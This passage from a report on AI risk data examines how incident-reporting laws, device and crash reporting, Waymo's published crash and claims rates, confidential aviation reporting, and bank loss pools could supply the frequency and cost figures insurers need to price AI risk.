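With luck, California will receive almost no reports, but an insurer would learn little from that. Suppose the law covers ten developers and none has a critical incident in a year. By the rule of three, ten developer-years without an incident are compatible with a rate as high as 0.3 per developer per year, or one incident every four months across the ten.

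### Connected devices

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. The requirement covers products already on the market as well as new ones. If burglars used a software flaw to open smart locks, the manufacturer would have to report it. It is less clear whether the manufacturer would have to report the faulty update that disabled 10,000 locks in the earlier example, because nobody attacked them.

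The Act excludes medical devices, so it wouldn't cover the infusion pumps. Under NIS2, a European hospital would have to report a cyberattack that seriously disrupted its work, including one on its pumps. Medical-device law would cover a wrong dose caused by an ordinary software fault in a pump.

In the United States, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to CISA. The agency proposed a rule in 2024 that would cover hospitals with at least 100 beds and makers of devices such as infusion pumps. It then missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version.

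The FDA's rules are the oldest of these and the closest to what the hospital's insurer needs. If a pump contributes to a patient's death, the hospital must tell both the FDA and the maker. If it contributes to a serious injury, the hospital must tell the maker, which must tell the FDA. The maker must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but could kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. The hospital does not have to report these malfunctions, so if a nurse notices a wrong dose in time and swaps the pump, the maker may never hear of it.

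### What a threshold does to the count

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) collects reports of health-record leaks both above and below a size threshold, so its rules show how much a threshold can hide. Hospitals and other health organisations must report a leak within 60 days if it affects 500 or more people, and HHS publishes these reports. They report smaller leaks once a year.

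| Leaks of health records reported for 2021 | Reports | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people or more | 609 | about 37 million |
| Fewer than 500 people | about 63,600 | about 320,000 |

An analyst who saw only the large leaks would miss 99% of the incidents but only 1% of the people affected. When a few large incidents cause most of the harm, high reporting thresholds therefore distort estimates of total losses less than estimates of frequency. Harm from AI may be concentrated in the same way, although triage errors seem more likely to harm patients one at a time. Nobody can check without collecting some of the small incidents.

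Secrecy can also make a complete set of incident reports useless to outsiders. For about two decades, the FDA let some device makers send certain reports in summary form to a database that the public couldn't search. That database held about 5.7 million reports when the agency opened it in 2019. Until then, anyone who used the public database to compare two devices might have been comparing one maker's full record with part of another's.

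### What breach-notification laws achieved

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff (2025), traces breach-reporting laws back to California, which in 2002 became the first state to require companies to report leaks of personal data. By the end of 2008 more than 40 states had such a law. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit organisation, recorded 157 breaches in 2005 and 656 in 2008. Companies were also putting more data online in those years, so the laws probably explain only part of the rise.

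Britain provides a cleaner test because its reporting duty began for most organisations on a single day, 25 May 2018, when the EU's data protection law took effect. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, received about 3,300 breach reports in the year to March 2018 and about 14,000 in roughly the first year of the new law. The number of breaches can't have quadrupled that quickly, so most organisations had presumably not been reporting them.

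Compulsory breach reports helped to create an insurance market in the US. Companies that reported breaches soon faced lawsuits, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal bills. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study that put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million and the cost of notifying people at $170,000. Their second essay, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), explains that most early cyber policies covered only data breaches because only breaches had reasonable records.

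The state laws may also have reduced harm. Romanosky, who later co-wrote RAND's study of AI insurance, estimated with two colleagues in 2011 that they cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. But the laws didn't generally require companies to report what a breach cost them. In 2016, Romanosky estimated costs from a commercial collection of about 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost less than $200,000.

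### What device reports achieved

The FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency identified recurring faults in software, alarms and batteries, and in 2010 it began asking manufacturers for more evidence of safety before approving new pumps. It could do this without knowing how many hours the pumps had run, because so many similar reports were clear evidence of a problem. An insurer would have needed those hours to work out from the reports which pump was safest.

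In 1986 the US government's audit office estimated that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the device problems that occurred in hospitals. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report, but compliance remained poor. After inspecting 17 hospitals, the FDA announced in 2016 that some had failed to report deaths or serious injuries. It thought other hospitals were probably no better.

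Manufacturers report far more often, but not always on time. Everhart and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, and 9% took more than six months.

The British and American experience suggests that a legal duty can multiply the number of reports several times and still leave most incidents unreported. Reports in Britain rose so quickly partly because organisations often know when they have lost data, and they risked large fines for not reporting it. A nurse who replaces a faulty pump has less reason to report the fault, and nobody is likely to find out if she doesn't.

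### The case for compulsory data

Schwarcz and Wolff think AI regulators should learn from the failure of a similar plan for cyber risk. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand cyber insurance. The department hoped insurers would learn from their claims which safeguards worked, then offer discounts to customers who used them.

That mostly didn't happen. Companies had no duty to report many kinds of attack, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers' claims files often didn't show which safeguards had been in place, because the lawyers who ran investigations preferred to keep that out of the record. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by the customer's revenue and industry. Ransomware attacks surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

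Congress passed CIRCIA two decades after California's breach law. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the government could have started collecting incident data 20 years sooner if it hadn't left the job to insurers, and that it shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. They praise California for focusing SB 53 on reporting rather than liability.

The argument is convincing for incidents that companies kept secret, since no insurer can count attacks on firms that are not its customers and tell nobody. It is less convincing for ransomware, because twenty years of older records might not have predicted the surge. Schwarcz and Wolff seem to accept this when they describe how quickly such data goes out of date. Prompt reports from thousands of companies might at least have revealed the surge earlier.

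SB 53 is also a weak example of what the two essays call for, which is data that insurers and governments can use to measure risks and compare safeguards. It will bring in only a few descriptions of extreme events. Regulators would need standardised fields to collect such data, though neither essay calls for them. For example, the Commission's draft form covers what the developer did after an incident but has no separate field for the safeguards in place beforehand. A regulator couldn't use it to compare hospitals where a nurse checks every ranking with hospitals where nobody does.

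Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit, arguing that their worries about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that a company can truthfully tell its insurer that it uses this safeguard even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. CSIS calls insurance the only cyber regulator that kept up with the technology, but it still wants the federal government to collect data on AI incidents, so the dispute is mainly about what insurers would do with the data.

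### What it costs to comply

In 2024, CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years. It put the cost at $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the government. The industry cost works out to about $6,700 per report, or $400 a year for each organisation covered. Many companies objected that the rule would cover too many organisations and require too much detail.

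Whether $6,700 is too much depends on the incident. It is less than 2% of the $400,000 cost of an average triage incident in the earlier example, but a third of the cost of a $20,000 complaint. A regulator that wants reports of small incidents therefore needs a much shorter form for them. The $6,700 figure is also a poor guide to the cost of reporting AI incidents, because an investigator may need longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death than whether someone broke into a server.

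Another objection is that companies will report too much to protect themselves from fines. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office found that more than 80% of the breach reports it closed in the first year required no action from the organisation. Staff had to read those reports and could have missed a serious one among them. Minor breaches still belong in an analyst's count, but reports of events that turn out not to be incidents distort it. The analyst can remove these if someone later corrects the record, as the final report in the Commission's draft allows.

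Companies can also write as little as possible in their reports, usually because they fear a lawsuit. A promise that the report isn't an admission of liability may help a little. Fixed fields for the version, the date and the type of harm would probably help more, because they leave lawyers less room for vague wording.

Duplicate reporting duties are a more serious problem. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. During an attack, a company's security staff may have to fill in several forms with different deadlines. If an analyst later merges the agencies' files, the same attack may appear several times.

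One of regulators' two main replies is to excuse companies from a second report. Taylor Wessing (2025) lists several EU laws, including NIS2 and the rules for medical devices, whose reporting rules limit what a developer must report under the AI Act. CIRCIA lets a company skip reporting to CISA if it has sent a similar report to another agency that has agreed to pass it on. But the one report a company does file may not mention AI, because the other law's form has no field for it.

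The other reply is to let companies report once through a shared portal, as the Commission proposed in 2025 for several EU cybersecurity and data protection laws. This is better for estimation because one report can include the fields each regulator needs, under a single reference number. The Commission's draft AI form is a partial step towards this, with a field for the other authorities that have already received a report.

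### What would make the reports useful for estimation

The most important change would be to collect exposure from every company that a law covers, including those with no incidents. Suppose a regulator receives 12 serious reports about one triage tool and 3 about another. It would probably investigate the first. If the developers also had to state how many patients their tools ranked, the regulator might learn that the first had ranked 6 million and the second 500,000. The rates would then be 2 and 6 per million, and the second tool would look three times as dangerous. (With only three incidents, that could still be chance.)

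Many US employers already have to report figures like these for workplace injuries. They send the government a yearly summary of their number of injuries, average number of employees and total hours worked. Employers with no injuries enter zeros for them. A triage developer could similarly report how many patients each version ranked.

Costs would need a later report, after the claim is settled. The regulator could require whoever pays the claim to report the amount with the incident's reference number. This would add work for hospitals and insurers, but only for incidents that lead to a payment.

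For less serious incidents, a yearly total would take far less work than thousands of separate reports. The FDA already lets makers of many devices summarise certain malfunctions every three months. European device law usefully requires manufacturers to tell regulators if minor incidents become significantly more frequent or more severe than expected, which means they have to track how often these incidents occur.

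The regulator would also have to release the results. It could publish totals for each type of product and let approved researchers and insurers see more under confidentiality rules. That would work better for hundreds of device makers than for a handful of frontier developers, because outsiders could tell from almost any table which developer had an incident.

The FDA once planned to collect data on exposure by requiring manufacturers to state on a form how many devices of each kind they had distributed and how many were in use, but it suspended those questions in 1996 and abolished the form in 2008. In the EU, the maker of an infusion pump has to write a yearly safety report that includes its sales volume and, where practicable, how often customers use the pump. The report goes to the private body that certifies the pump. Regulators can ask to see it and could combine it with the incident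 reports to estimate how often a given pump causes serious harm, but a hospital's insurer has no right to see the figures.

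## Driverless cars: an AI system with measured risk

Driverless taxis are the main exception to the shortage of data on AI risk, largely because one operator, Alphabet's Waymo, voluntarily publishes its mileage. Anyone can calculate its crashes per mile and compare that rate with human drivers'. Insurers can make the same comparison using liability claims, because they hold decades of claims against human drivers.

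### The crash reports

In 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. Driver-assistance systems steer and brake while a person supervises. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

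At first, operators of automated driving systems had to report almost any contact that caused damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the reporting threshold, effective 16 June 2025.

| Crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | Report | Report | 5 days |
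| Vehicle towed away | Report | No report | 5 days |
| Other damage above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Damage up to $1,000, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Damage up to $1,000, if another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report | None |

The new reporting threshold in the last row makes it harder to compare counts from before and after June 2025. Other drivers often bump into automated cars that are standing still, and many of those bumps are no longer reported. A fall in reports after that date could therefore come entirely from the new threshold.

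The amendment also dropped the requirement that companies with no crashes file a monthly report. An analyst now can't tell from the file whether a company that submitted nothing had no crashes or failed to report them. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

In May 2026, NHTSA kept these rules unchanged, though it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It rejected requests to collect near misses and total mileage, explaining that the order is an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for comparing companies. The agency expects about 5,400 reportable crashes involving automated driving systems a year and estimates that each report takes two hours to prepare.

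The raw file needs a lot of cleaning. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and found 977 separate incidents, partly because two companies often reported the same crash. They then removed incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car, which left 736 incidents. Some companies had also filed driver-assistance crashes as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still correcting those entries.

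### The miles

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and breaks the total down by city. Other operators publish little or nothing, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. California's utilities regulator collects some trip and mileage data, which outsiders can use to partly check Waymo's figures for that state.

A crash rate is valid only if the crashes and the miles come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database by autonomous miles in California and got 1.67 per million miles, close to the national rate of police-reported crashes. But the incidents came from several places and included near misses, while the miles came from California alone, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

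### Recomputing a crash rate

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers. They read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This let them compare Waymo's crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

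They counted 64 such crashes in 49.957 million driverless miles, and 900,509 human crash involvements in about 222 billion miles:

Waymo: 64 / 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 900,509 / 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate is therefore 68% lower. An exact Poisson interval for a count of 64 crashes runs from 49.3 to 81.7, or 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles. That is 60% to 76% below the human rate, whose crash count is large enough to add almost no statistical error. Teoh and colleagues published almost the same range.

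The upper limit of Waymo's rate is only 1.7 times the lower limit, compared with about 14 times for the triage tool with three incidents in 1,000 system-years.

### Insurance claims

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared liability claims, which other people make after a crash for injuries or property damage. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes these claims as a proxy for collisions where the driver was at fault.

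The first comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), covered 3.8 million driverless miles. The driverless cars had no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. The driverless rate was based on only three claims, so the true rate could have been from about 0.2 to 2.3 per million miles.

The larger study, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), covered 25.3 million miles. Its human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, adjusted to the postal areas where Waymo operates.

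| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% (78% to 95%) |
| Injury | 26 | 2 | 92% (72% to 99%) |

The intervals in the table use the exact Poisson range for Waymo's counts and treat the human figures as known. The study also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 86% and 90% in that comparison, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

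Claims fell further than crashes, probably because Waymo's cars rarely cause the crashes they are in. The driver behind usually pays for a rear-end collision. Among two-vehicle collisions of this kind, Teoh and colleagues found 13 in which another vehicle ran into the back of a driverless Waymo and two in which the Waymo hit the car in front.

The study counted claims but did not publish what they cost. If a property claim cost $6,000 on average and an injury claim $25,000, human drivers would cost an insurer about $44,000 in claims per million miles, and Waymo about $4,100.

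The second figure is much less certain than the first, partly because it depends on only 11 claims. A single $10 million settlement during those 25.3 million miles would have added about $395,000 per million miles, nine times the entire cost for human drivers. Claims against private drivers are also a doubtful guide to severity, because many drivers have little cover and few assets, whereas an injured person's lawyer knows that Alphabet can pay. Insurance Journal reports a view that motor insurance could become more like product liability as responsibility moves from drivers to fleet managers and manufacturers, which would make past claims against drivers even less reliable as a guide.

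### Whether to trust a company's own figures

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its employees wrote or co-wrote much of the research. But it publishes the identification numbers of the crash reports it uses, so others can repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is more independent, but it relies on Waymo's mileage data and Waymo's descriptions of its own crashes.

Those descriptions leave things out. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to judge from the text of all operators' reports whether the police would normally hear of each crash. Among crashes for which the form named a police agency, the model classed 46% as not reportable because the text never mentioned the police. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, the share was 18%. These omissions shouldn't affect how Teoh and colleagues treated airbag deployment, which they took from a separate field,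 but they relied on the text for most other details.

Teoh and colleagues' check on police involvement is less reassuring than they suggest. Police appear on the forms for 16% of the crashes they judged too minor to report, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the clearly reportable ones. These shares imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as reportable, yet they concluded that they had, if anything, counted too many.

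Applying the same shares to Waymo's driverless crashes would give about 83 crashes instead of 64, and a rate 59% below the human rate instead of 68%. Even this adjustment may overstate Waymo's crashes, since people might be quicker to call the police about a car with nobody in it.

### Which human drivers to compare

The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 90% fewer than its human baseline of 6.71. Teoh and colleagues' data give a human rate of only about 1.3 for the San Francisco area, which would make Waymo's reported rate 48% lower.

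Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. This would raise a rate of 1.3 to about 1.9. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter suburbs, while Waymo weights its baseline towards the streets where its cars drive most.

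Waymo's baseline seems closer to the right comparison, because a taxi that spends the day in central San Francisco replaces drivers who would have been there too. But it depends on a model of how risk varies between streets, and it uses a national estimate of under-reporting that may not fit San Francisco. The IIHS baseline needs fewer assumptions and probably makes Waymo look worse than it is. Across all cities, removing the under-reporting correction reduces Waymo's advantage in injury crashes only from 82% to about 74%.

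Critics also object that driverless cars drive on easier roads. Both comparisons leave out freeways, so they can't be used to judge how Waymo's cars perform there. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without data on how many miles Waymo's cars and human drivers travel on roads with each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from Waymo's cars driving on slower roads.

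Towing can overstate the severity of a crash involving an automated car, because operators have to collect a car that can't restart itself, even if it has only a broken sensor. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did.

Empty cars also reduce injuries. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the car. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Insurers benefit from empty cars because there are no occupants to compensate.

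Vehicle-miles may be the wrong unit for a city deciding whether to allow more robotaxis. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state filings that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If the same share of miles in the IIHS study had carried no passenger, Waymo would have had about 2.6 crashes per million miles with a passenger, 37% below the human rate instead of 68%. Human taxi drivers also cover many miles without a passenger, so 37% is too low for a comparison with taxis.

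### Deaths and new software

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledged that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes. Even 50 million miles were too few to draw conclusions about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless Waymos over that distance, but only 1.1 would be expected at the human rate in their data (4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles). A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes.

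At the same rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal involvements. One would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but two would be too many. These counts also include crashes regardless of who was at fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

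Serious injuries are common enough to compare with a baseline. Waymo's published rates imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, while its baseline predicts about 58. A count of three has the same wide interval here as it did for the triage tool, 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 is far below 58. A few incidents can show whether a system is safer than the alternative if someone has measured the alternative's incident rate.

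Waymo also changed its software during all of these studies. In the IIHS data, the crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The software may have improved, but the 2023 figure is based on 16 crashes, and chance alone could explain the difference. Outsiders can't easily sort the crashes by software version, because NHTSA lets companies ask to keep the version confidential.

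Fast growth makes this less of a problem than it is for the triage tool. Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as in the whole IIHS study. An analyst could discard all data older than six months and still have a fairly precise crash rate, though not a fatality rate.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging, although its staff knew about it.

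California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December. The fines were far smaller than the loss of the business, so other operators have a strong reason to report fully, at least when they think a regulator would discover an omission.

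Regulators found out in this case because the crash was notorious and there was video. They are less likely to discover an omission in one of several thousand routine reports. NHTSA compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, but in 2026 it rejected calls for independent verification, partly because checking would delay the reports.

The omission concealed how badly the car had performed, which could have misled anyone estimating severity. It would not have changed Cruise's crash count, because the company did report a crash. As part of the settlement, NHTSA required Cruise to report its number of vehicles and miles driven, which the agency still doesn't require from operators in general.

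### What other AI systems lack

Driver-assistance systems show how easily such an estimate can fail, even for cars. NHTSA's order covers these systems too, but the cars are driven by their owners, and the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or someone complains. Tesla filed most of the reports, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes more to the size of its fleet than to greater danger per mile. That explanation is hard to check because the order doesn't require manufacturers to report how many miles people drove with the system on. A robotaxi operator runs every car itself, so it knows how many crashes its cars had and how many miles they drove.

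Other AI systems and devices lack more of what made the Waymo estimates possible.

| | Driverless taxis | Chatbots | AI agents | Household devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Miles | Conversations, which vary greatly in risk | Tasks or actions, which vary even more | Hours in use, which the maker may not know |
| Visible harm | Usually, and at once | Often private, delayed or with several causes | Sometimes, but often only inside the company | Fires are visible, stolen data is not |
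| Reports of minor incidents | Required | Not required | Not required | Mostly not required |
| Existing claims system | Motor liability | Lawsuits, with few settled claims | Claims under several other policies | Home insurance, which may not record the device |
| Human or older baseline | Police and insurance records | Hardly any | Some records of employees' errors | Some records for ordinary locks and appliances |

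Exposure is probably the easiest of these to supply for chatbots, because developers already count conversations. They could publish the number by model version and broad subject, so that an analyst could divide cases of harmful medical advice by the number of medical conversations rather than by all conversations. The harm would still be difficult to count. A car crash leaves visible damage, and police or engineers can usually establish how it happened. But if a person follows a chatbot's bad advice and becomes ill a month later, the doctor may never hear about the chatbot.

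A company could log every action its AI agents take and notice at once that one had deleted a database. But if the company repairs the damage itself, no outsider makes a claim that would alert an insurer. A motor insurer hears about a crash because the other driver wants money, whereas many of an agent's mistakes harm nobody outside the company.

A smart lock is more like a car in that it is a physical device, and an owner who is locked out will notice. But most locksmith bills are too small for owners to claim on their home insurance. The manufacturer could count lockouts and hours of use, but it would still need customers to report what each lockout cost.

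## Confidential reporting and shared loss pools

Waymo gains by publishing its mileage because the figures make its cars look safe. A hospital with forty triage errors has no such reason to publish them, but it might report them in confidence or join a *loss pool*, in which firms contribute loss records and receive combined, anonymised results. Aviation has had confidential reporting for 50 years, and banks have pooled their loss data for more than 20.

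### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control near Washington's Dulles airport and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines.

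The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by paying NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. Pilots would hesitate to report their mistakes to the FAA because it can suspend their licences, whereas NASA has no power to punish them. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it opened. The total for February 2026 was lower, at 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of those, other civilian pilots 16% and flight attendants 15%.

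NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send a warning, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
2. They group it with any other reports of the same event and decide whether it needs a full analysis. An analyst may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
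4. The edited version of a fully analysed report goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The analysts are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics. NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

Reporters also get a limited *safe harbour*, a legal promise that the report won't be used against them. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from radar, and record that the pilot broke a rule. But the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

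- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it

The returned strip is the proof. It gives pilots a personal reason to report, which a promise of secrecy alone would not.

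ASRS collects near misses and minor incidents because NASA forwards reports of accidents to the authorities with the names attached. An exact copy for AI would accept a report that a nurse had caught a wrong ranking, but not a report of the death that cost the hospital $600,000.

ASRS does find hazards, and it has issued more than 8,150 warnings. After a 2023 warning about markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

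### Why the reports cannot give a rate

The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to identify trends or the most common kinds of event. NASA doesn't check the reports for accuracy, and nobody knows what share of events pilots report. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) also objects that the reports can't produce valid measures of safety, because the reporters are volunteers rather than a random sample.

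NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. By 2023 the total was back to 106,087. Dividing by the number of flights would remove the effect of the pandemic, but the result would still measure how often people report incidents, not how often incidents happen. Pilots have a stronger reason to report a mistake if they think radar recorded it than if they think nobody noticed, so better radar could increase the number of reports even if pilots made no more mistakes.

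Air traffic controllers sent only 3% of the reports in February 2026. They have less need of NASA's programme because they have a separate one with its own rules on penalties, so their low share is not evidence that they rarely make mistakes.

Even a perfect count of near misses might not predict accidents. The National Research Council found that no one had shown that minor incidents, or the other substitute measures analysts use, reliably predict an increase in fatal accidents. An insurer that hoped to use the number of errors nurses catch to price the risk of triage deaths would have to establish that link itself.

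Aviation has better sources for estimating rates. Many airlines analyse flight-recorder data, which can cover every flight by a suitably equipped plane, including flights on which nothing went wrong. These data show that a plane came in too fast, but not what the pilot was trying to do. ASRS reports supply that kind of detail. A hospital could combine its triage tool's log with its nurses' reports in the same way.

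Under a 2005 law, American hospitals can already send confidential reports of errors and near misses, which would include triage errors, to *patient safety organisations*. The law protects these reports from use in most lawsuits. But hospitals choose what to send, so the reports have the same weakness as ASRS's, and the confidentiality rules make it hard for an insurer to use them.

### How banks exchange losses

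Banks went further in 2002, when a dozen of them founded the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association (ORX) to exchange records of *operational losses*, which come from fraud, system failures, lawsuits and human error but not from bad loans. After five years ORX had 36 members and records of 63,554 loss events totaling €21.8 billion, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. It now has data from 79 banks on 1,292,110 events, with total losses of €674 billion (ORX, 2026).

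Each bank submits its losses in a common format, and ORX removes the bank's name before other members see them. Only members can see the global data, so a bank can't benefit from other banks' reports without contributing its own. The Basel II rules of 2004 gave banks another reason to join. A bank could save money by using its own model to calculate capital for operational losses, but it had to take other firms' losses into account. No rule gives hospitals or AI developers a similar reason to join a pool.

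ORX collects only losses of €20,000 or more, which keeps the work manageable. In the triage example, where the average incident costs $400,000, a $20,000 threshold would exclude about 11% of incidents but only 0.3% of the total cost. The remaining losses would average about $449,000, so an analyst who multiplied that average by a count of all incidents would overestimate the expected loss by 12%.

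For cheap devices, the same threshold could exclude every loss. None of the 3,000 locksmith bills from the faulty smart-lock update would reach it unless the pool counted them as a single loss of $450,000.

A bank also has to decide how far another bank's loss applies to itself. One common method adjusts for size:

adjusted loss = original loss × (own income / other bank's income)ᵃ

Suppose a bank is adjusting a €10 million loss from another bank with ten times its income. If *a* is 1, losses grow in proportion to income and the adjusted loss is €1 million. If *a* is 0.25, it is €5.6 million. An early study by Jimmy Shih and colleagues (2000) found that a firm's size explained only about 5% of the variation in its losses, which suggests that a proportional adjustment would shrink the larger bank's losses far too much.

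Hospitals would probably need to adjust less for severity, since a missed case of sepsis costs about the same in a small hospital as in a large one, but they would need to adjust frequency for the number of patients. In both industries, the adjustment requires some information about the contributor's size, which makes the contributor easier to identify unless the pool gives the size only as a range.

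ORX's main exchange took more than two decades to reach its present size, and exchanges for newer kinds of loss start with almost no data. ORX's separate exchange for cyber and information security events has more than 500 events and 35 subscribers, according to ORX's sales material. An AI exchange would probably start smaller, because banks would first have to identify which of their losses involved AI.

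### What cyber insurance managed without a common pool

AI insurers mention cyber insurance more than any other precedent. CSIS estimates that it took roughly 20 years to grow from niche policies in the late 1990s to a mainstream product in the late 2010s. Insurers never systematically pooled their incident data during that time.

In 2015 a working group convened by the US Department of Homeland Security listed 16 kinds of information that a shared repository of cyber incidents should hold, including the cost of each incident. The department never built the repository. In 2021 seven large insurers founded CyberAcuView to combine their cyber data, but by then its members had been selling cyber insurance for years. Some insurers were reluctant to share data because they saw their claims files as a competitive advantage.

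The American Academy of Actuaries found in April 2026 that cyber insurers had no commonly adopted way to classify their data. Some insurers don't record details such as how the attacker got in, because adding a field can require expensive changes to an old claims system.

Companies have shared warnings about attacks more successfully. The US government began encouraging industries to set up *information sharing and analysis centres* (ISACs) in 1998, and banks, hospitals and power companies now have them. If attackers break into one hospital through a flaw in its infusion pumps, the health ISAC can tell other hospitals which pumps to check. Members share the addresses attackers use, samples of malicious software and advice on defence. They generally don't share how many pumps they have or what an attack cost, so an insurer can use the warnings to question a customer but not to calculate a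 premium.

Sharing can also decline over time. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automatic system for exchanging signs of cyberattacks, and the department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Pilots, by contrast, have a new reason to file a report with ASRS each time they make a mistake.

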